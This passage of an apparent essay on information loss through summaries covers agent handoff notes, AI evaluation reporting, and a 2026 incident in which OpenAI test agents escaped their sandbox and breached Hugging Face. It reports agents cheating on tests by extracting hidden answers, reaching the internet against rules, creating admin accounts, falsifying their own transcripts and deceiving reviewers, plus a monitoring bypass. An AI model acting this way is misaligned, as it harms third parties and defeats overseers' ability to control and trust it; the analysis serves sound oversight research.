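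*BooookScore* (2024), by Yapei Chang, Kyle Lo and colleagues, compared merging partial summaries in layers with updating a single running summary as the model moves through the book. Merging gave more coherent results, while updating preserved more detail. In *FABLES* (2024), Yekyung Kim, Yapei Chang and colleagues asked people who had already read 26 recent books to check merged summaries of them. About 90% of the best model's claims were accurate. But the readers also noticed that the summaries omitted events and characters and gave too much space to the end of the book, which checking the claims alone would not have revealed.

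Litu Ou and Mirella Lapata (2025) warned in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that merging summaries can amplify errors. They gave the model passages from the original document as it combined its summaries, which improved the results on novels and legal documents.

None of these studies could separate the harm done by keeping a summary short from the harm done by basing it on another summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the two using 56 small text games. Each game had hidden rules that its designer could state in 300 characters. Players nearly always won with the designer's note and nearly always lost without it. Each game lasted eight "lives", and the starting position changed every time, so only an understanding of the rules could help the next player.

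In the basic arrangement, a new agent played each life, knowing only what its predecessor had written in a 300-character note. It then used that note and its own experience to write the next one. The table gives one model's average scores in the later lives. The model is gpt-6.1-sol, and the scores are from the ten games in which this arrangement lowered its scores the most.

| What the player received | Score out of 5 |
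|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The record itself | 4.29 |
| The record and its own memory of playing every life | 4.24 |

Replacing the player did not lower the score. Condensing the full record into one note lowered it by 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.8. The ten games exaggerate the effect because Liu chose them for their large losses. Across all 56 games, the scores were 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 with notes written from the full record, and 4.41 for a single player with a complete memory. The order was the same for the two other models Liu tested this way, although for the weakest of them, condensing the full record into one note lowered the score about as much as writing each note from the previous one.

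The relay chains of news articles lost information that was in the first text, whereas Liu's agents mostly failed to add rules that were missing from their notes. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too nearly 90% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. Some rules become clear only when a player compares several lives, and by then the details of the earlier lives are gone because nobody knew they mattered. Similarly, no single flight could show the link between cold and O-ring damage.

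Scores barely changed when Liu asked the agents to revise the old note instead of replacing it, to mark what they had verified, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Reminders worked for Graeber and colleagues' participants because they already knew what they were leaving out, but a reminder can't help a writer state a rule they haven't worked out. Longer notes helped. For gpt-6.1-sol, ordinary 1,500-character notes did somewhat better than 300-character notes written from the full record, and for the other two models they did slightly worse. The extra room probably let the agents include observations that nobody could yet explain.

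The games are artificial, and the size of the loss may be different in real work. In the earlier video-game experiment that Liu used as a model, chains of human players learned about as fast as individuals. But those players did not face a new starting position each time, so one player could pass a useful route to the next.

### Keeping the evidence within reach

Rereading the entire record before writing each summary soon takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which an agent carries a short statement of its current facts, hypotheses and tasks, and archives every action and its result. Each item in the statement can have reference numbers pointing to the results that support it, much as sentences in the climate summaries refer to chapter sections.

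A simple program can look up the references for the agent. Suppose the agent opens a file at step 6, decides that a certain setting is causing a fault, changes the setting and marks the job as complete. After that, the agent can no longer see the file's contents. If a test fails at step 24, the program treats the failure as a sign that the earlier diagnosis may be wrong and can restore the contents. The agent can then reconsider both the file and its diagnosis.

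Zheng and colleagues tested which evidence such a program should bring back. They ran each method three times on 150 software repairs. All four methods in the table used the same kind of statement and archive.

| Evidence the program brought back | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| Evidence linked to the agent's current facts and unfinished jobs | 80.0% |
| The most recent evidence | 80.9% |
| Evidence matching keywords | 83.3% |
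| Linked evidence, including that behind completed jobs when something went wrong | 86.9% |

References alone helped little, since following only those for current work did no better than showing the latest results. The gain of 6.9 points came from reopening the evidence behind conclusions that the agent had treated as settled. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in each of the three runs, though all three used the same 150 repairs. Zheng and colleagues do not report a significance test for the smaller gain over keyword matching. They also could not establish that their system repairs more faults than its strongest rival, which completed 83.8%. With a different model, the rival completed 113 repairs and theirs 111.

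The agent did much worse when given its complete history, completing 68% of the repairs and processing about eight times as much text. Attaching the whole source to a summary therefore preserves the evidence but doesn't ensure that the reader finds the relevant part, as Jev's errors with the complete log also suggest.

The system works well for software partly because the agent knows to look back when a test fails. Many omissions produce no such signal. If a note omits an allergy, the doctor reading it has no reason to open the transcript, and the first sign of trouble may be the patient's reaction to a drug.

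## How AI test results become a number and then a decision

Before releasing a model, an AI company runs so many tests that no one could read all the results. Each test produces a *transcript*, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or another language model, gives the transcript a verdict. The company combines the verdicts into scores, describes the scores in a report and decides whether to release the model, but most outsiders see only a headline.

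| Stage | What drops out | Who could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Behaviour that no task brings out | Nobody, without writing new tasks |
| Test run | How the model performs with other software or settings | Anyone with access to the model |
| Transcript | Reasoning that the test software does not save or the developer does not share | At most, the developer |
| Grader | Everything in the transcript except the verdict | Anyone with the transcripts |
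| Aggregate score | Which tests the model failed, and how badly | Anyone with the individual verdicts |
| Written report | Tests, methods and doubts that the writers leave out | The developer, and outside evaluators who are free to publish |
| Headline | Test conditions and margins of error | Any reader who opens the report |
| Release decision | Objections that did not prevail | People who were in the room |

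A reader needs only a few minutes to recover what a headline leaves out. Information lost at earlier stages is harder to recover because few people have the necessary access, and no record contains what the task set left out. If no test gives a model the chance to flatter someone, reading every transcript will not show whether it does.

Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe a system at Cisco that saves the output of every stage, including meeting transcripts, reference answers, summaries, verdicts and reports, so that someone can audit a test months later. They used it to compare three models on 114 meetings. The models differed least in accuracy, and chance could explain which one ranked first. A different model's summaries were clearly the most complete. White House press briefings, about half of the meetings,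 were harder to summarise accurately than the rest. A single average over all meetings and measures would have hidden both the difference in completeness and the difficulty of the briefings.

### One severe transcript in a thousand

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of an AI agent. In 20 of them, the agent misbehaves, usually by claiming to have run a check that it skipped. In one of the 20, it deletes a customer's only backup. The developer knows none of this yet. Its grader catches 80% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, so the expected number of flags is

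0.8 × 20 + 0.01 × 980 = 16 + 9.8 ≈ 26.

This gives a rate of 2.6%, which is not far from the true 2%. The estimate is too high because the grader missed four problems but raised ten false alarms. A reviewer then reads five of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random. On average, about three contain a real problem, so the reviewer might lower the estimate to 1.6%. Either figure is a reasonable guide to how often the agent misbehaves.

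The reviewer reads about the deleted backup only if the grader flagged that transcript and it is among the five. The probability of this is

0.8 × 5/26 ≈ 0.15.

So there is about an 85% chance that the report will go to the decision-maker before any person has read about the worst thing the agent did. The reported rate doesn't reflect it either, since the rate would be the same if all 20 problems were skipped checks.

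A random sample works well for estimating a rate but is a poor way to find a rare event. Reading all 26 flagged transcripts would raise the chance of finding the severe case to 80%, and would take one person about six and a half hours at fifteen minutes each. The grader could also rate the severity of each problem so that the reviewer starts with the worst, but this helps only if the grader recognises severe cases. Language models are poor at noticing omissions, so a grader that looks for false statements may give a mild rating to an agent that did something destructive and never mentioned it.

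Neither remedy helps with the 20% chance that the grader did not flag the severe transcript. The reviewer could also read five of the other 974 transcripts, but that would find the severe one in about one in a thousand attempts.

### What a second grader adds

A second grader can catch some of what the first one missed, for example when the two are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently.

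| Verdicts | Transcripts | Real problems among them | Chance that the severe case is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag it | 13 | 13 | 64% |
| Only one flags it | 26 | 6 | 32% |
| Neither flags it | 961 | 1 | 4% |

The two graders each flag 26 transcripts, but they disagree about 26 transcripts in total, and one in four of those contains a real problem. A report that gives only the number each grader flagged would suggest perfect agreement.

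The way the developer combines the verdicts therefore affects both the reported rate and the chance that a reviewer sees the severe case. If the developer counts a problem only when both graders flag it, the rate falls to 1.3%, and the severe case has a 36% chance of being left out. If one flag is enough, the rate rises to 3.9%, but the reviewer gets a list of 39 transcripts that almost certainly includes the severe case. Averaging the graders' rates gives 2.6%, the same as one grader alone, and discards the information the second grader added. Reporting the three groups separately preserves the disagreement and shows a reviewer where to look.

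The overlap also helps estimate how many problems both graders missed. Suppose reviewers check every flag and find that each grader caught 16 real problems, with an average of 12.8 caught by both. The second grader therefore caught 80% of the problems the first one caught. If it also caught 80% of all problems, there are about 20 in total. Together the graders found 19.2, so they both missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

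The estimated total will be too low if the graders share a weakness. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will tend to miss the same problems, so they will agree more often. A second grader that works differently is more useful to a developer, even if it is slightly less accurate.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published three estimates of the same ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest more than 20 times the lowest. The ability was the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

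GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
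|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the run as a failure assumes that it could not, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving out such runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

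METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would reasonably conclude that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. They would not know how weak the evidence for that conclusion was, or that the model had cheated. The cheating may matter more than the time horizon to a company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised.

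METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon.

Transformer put the failed measurement in its headline and gave the figure in hours only in the article, so the headline did not cause the loss in this case.

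The frequency of detected misbehaviour is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A chart of flagged incidents would not distinguish this from a real improvement.

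### The same puzzles with a better memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives several scores for one model, but here the scores differ because of how the test was run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI has noted that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

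In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Much of the gap may come from the kind of loss Liu found in agents that knew earlier games only from short notes. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined the official harness with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the model lost the reasoning behind its plans, although it could still see its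 past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the oldest moves instead of deleting them raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Both of Astra's scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A company choosing a product should look at the score from the harness closest to the one it will use. The higher score is more relevant to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because users can put better software around the model afterward.

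On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the comparison that spread, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, was between Sol's 7.8% and the 99.9% that Astra scored on a different harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this mistake. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores and the settings on launch day, so anyone could have found the correct comparison.

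But readers can't easily check a report that changes. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some of the changes favoured a competitor. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups. That may explain the changes, but readers of the post also needed to know about them. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

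ARC Prize also declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person) because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Even a perfect score on them can't show how a model handles open-ended work.

### Correct answers that failed the test

Scores can also be wrong because the grader is. For the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a collection of automatic tests, and a model gets credit only if its code passes all of them. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

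- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description did not mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra work. The description of one problem covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

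The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had difficulty solving them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve these 82, the highest possible score would be 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which casts doubt on the benchmark because the model may have relied on memorized information. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

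Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel out and leave a plausible figure, as with the missed problems and false alarms in the hypothetical example. A reader could not tell from the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months whether models had improved at programming or had been trained on more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the score. It had also used gains on the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities.

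OpenAI's original reviewers had missed these faults despite checking carefully. In 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that appeared sound. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked it if any of them raised an issue. This low threshold for rechecking probably helped, but so did knowing which problems models kept failing, information the original reviewers didn't have.

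OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Testers who felt that something was off

In the cases so far, someone who saw only the number would have missed something in the records. But when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the people who decided to release the update knew about the doubts about it and gave them less weight than the numbers. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their own doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

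OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for flattery | None existed |

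OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it was not an independent check on the training. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial included the same kind of ratings among its measures. A model that had learned to please users would score well on them whether or not its answers were good for those users.

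The testers' warning was also vague. None of them had explicitly reported flattery, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time. A favourable percentage can easily outweigh a general sense that something is off. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem on the night before the Challenger launch because they could not put a number on the danger. A test for flattery might have turned the testers' impression into a score that the decision-makers would have had to justify ignoring.

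OpenAI wrote this account after it knew the outcome, so the testers' comments may look more prophetic now than they did at the time. Experts who spend days with a new model probably often find something slightly odd about it. It is hard to say how much weight the comments deserved without knowing how often such impressions precede a real problem. The account is still unusually useful because it records objections that were overruled.

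The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

### What outside evaluators get to see

An outside evaluator can sometimes recover what a company's own report leaves out, if the company gives it enough access and lets it publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked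 conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Companies also summarise their evaluators' findings. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company gave its own summary of their key findings. A reader of that summary is one step further from the transcripts and relies on the account of the company whose model was tested.

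Evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are no common rules for what these reports must include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each included useful details that the other two did not. At least some of the omissions were probably due to habit, since a competitor had been able to publish the same kind of detail.

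Evaluators often have little time as well. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before release, but gave it four. Readers can learn this only because SecureBio published the dates. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, so anything the omitted work might have found was never recorded.

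A few evaluators have recently worked inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's activity so that the monitoring skipped it. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have found this weakness, because it was in the company's own systems.

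The second visit came after OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI but still relied partly on summaries. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

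METR has also tried to make redactions less misleading. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The published version of the risk report opens by stating that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know that someone who saw the missing material considers it unimportant. The delegates in Berlin rejected a footnote that would have served a similar purpose for the climate summary.

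That trust depends partly on money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, but it does accept free use of the companies' models. According to NPR, METR told readers of one report that this free use gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products, and neither company's press release presented that arrangement as a potential conflict of interest.

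It is harder to find out what boards see. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. An evaluator could read the minutes to check what directors had heard, but companies have a reason to refuse, because sharing minutes with an outsider may allow a court to compel their disclosure.

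### Whether companies act on the findings

A finding can get through every stage intact and still change nothing. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by governments, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the 1,120 findings in these reports as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company, and 179 of those 211 as significant risks.

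For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

The 86% is based on what companies have documented in public, so it is an upper limit on how often they did nothing. A company counts as not having responded if it fixed a fault without crediting the evaluator, or if it had already found the fault itself and was working on it. Companies may also keep quiet about a fix to avoid alerting attackers to the weakness. The true share of ignored findings could be much lower, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

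*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to check how a company has dealt with problems found in testing without publishing everything. The company would document how it responded to each problem and send the record to the evaluator and to a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then test the system again, including for new faults the correction might have caused. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, while a business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's own setting. For example, a hospital could learn that a model leaves allergies out of its notes without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

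## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the seven weeks before the breach. Agents that should have been working alone and offline had reached the internet and were leaving messages for one another, which was more specific than the GPT-4o testers' sense that the model was slightly off.

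The dates come from a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published by OpenAI on 26 August 2026.

### Who noticed what

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | How they interpreted it | Whom they told | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an alert from a monitoring tool | Agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages and moving through the network | Not stated | The run continued |
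| 5 July | Incident responders, after an internal service failed | An administrator-level compromise of the service | Leaders of incident response, and JFrog, which makes the software | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Responders, after an alert about unusual account activity | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the next day | OpenAI stopped the runs |

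The record is least detailed for May. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software, and the note grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone else.

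On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the alert to agents using the message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or why. Agents had created two administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, but responders apparently did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

They found it then because the agents' activity had knocked out the service late on 4 July. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, a monitoring alert started the investigation, but according to the timeline at the end, responders noticed the unusual activity while repairing the service. If the timeline is right, the crash did more to expose the agents than the monitoring did. The responders closed the weakness they had found and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet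 at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and they had a new message board later that day.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the breach ended. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

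On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that address, but if it was by 17 July, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier.

The agents could see much more of this than any employee. METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

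### Why nobody stopped the tests in time

OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. When testing resumed, neither group's information had reached the leaders handling the July incident.

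The best explanation is that staff judged each warning separately, and each seemed fairly harmless on its own. A leak in a training run could be treated as a fault for engineers to fix, an alert about hacking was unsurprising during a hacking test, and a compromised service could be rebuilt. Together, the warnings showed that agents in separate runs had been finding ways onto the internet for weeks and telling one another about them. As this pattern suggested, closing one weakness did not stop them.

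The failure is almost the reverse of an information cascade, because the July responders relied on their own evidence but apparently lacked the earlier findings that would have changed what that evidence meant.

Staff may also have had no clear duty to act. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It also says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A team that saw something odd in May might therefore have had no obvious person to tell. This explanation fits the later warnings less well, because on 27 June on-call staff considered stopping the run, and on 5 July responders took the service offline.

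It is unclear whether a summary or a reviewer also weakened the warning, because OpenAI has not published the alert, the responders' notes or any messages about them. The reviewer's advice of 27 June was more reassuring than the finding it was based on. Leaders may have received both, only the advice, or neither. If they received only the advice, this was a case of uncertainty absorption.

OpenAI also does not say whether the responders had grown used to agents cheating, as shuttle managers had grown used to eroded seals. They may well have, since OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem in all current leading models. The responders may also have handled many alerts that month that came to nothing. That would be a good excuse for missing a vague signal, but it is a weaker one here because they had already confirmed that the agents were communicating.

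### How the accounts of the warnings differ

OpenAI says in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter post it says they "should have". In the post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated the early signs contributed to the incident. The technical report has no equally direct statement, so someone who read only that report would miss the admission. The shorter version is the more self-critical of the two, even though summaries often drop a writer's doubts.

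The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* changed the claim again, attributing to OpenAI a statement that appears in neither document. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI responded on 5 July and the breach still happened.

The same article mentions the internal team but also states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. This attributes one team's observation to the whole company and hides the main problem, which is that people elsewhere in the company seem not to have known.

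### What the outside investigators could check

The independent assessment does not help trace the warnings. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions, mostly about the models and how they behaved. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which included the alert of 27 June, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw one transcript from before the rebuild and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI alone.

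Shorter accounts leave out the earlier part of the period. Even Greenblatt (2026), who was one of the investigators, gives the scope as 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Those dates fairly describe the evidence the investigators had, but readers can't tell from them that the June alert fell within the agreed dates and that the agreed questions still excluded it.

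The investigators had much better evidence about what the agents did, partly because they tested whether that evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

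OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They also learned for the first time, on this third visit, that agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts, in at least 96 cases. A report based on the original selection would have left this out. The investigators had warned in their second draft that they could be missing important events, but they could not say what those events were.

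### From 1.2 million entries to 91 pages

The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Computer programs sorted these into more than 70,000 messages and files. METR then relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts:

- In twelve separate sweeps, the model looked for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rated each relevant passage from 1 to 5.
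- Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a sample of the rest, and wrote up what they found.
- The investigators read selected passages and as much as they could of the resulting analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

For three of the sweeps, they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis, so some findings the model had extracted probably went unused.

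The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. METR also states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

The investigators caught several mistakes by the model. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first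 write-up might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

A second reviewer prone to missing the same things as the first made the summary worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. The investigators noticed no lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it.

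METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The assessment explains the agents' motives more clearly than OpenAI's technical report, which describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that a grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's shorter post also describes this mistaken belief. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have deterred agents that already had them.

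### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents or answer her question about them. METR only summarises the instructions, saying that each agent had to use one specified weakness and would fail if it used another. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems is also unclear because it fell outside the independent investigation. This gap is important because that attack triggered the alert that finally exposed the agents.

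The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a fuller investigation would need access to training data to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred there. That could show how much there was to notice in May. Investigators would need internal messages and interviews with staff to find out who was told.

State governments may obtain some of these. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that others have asked it to preserve documents. European law may be less useful. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was for internal research only.

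### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

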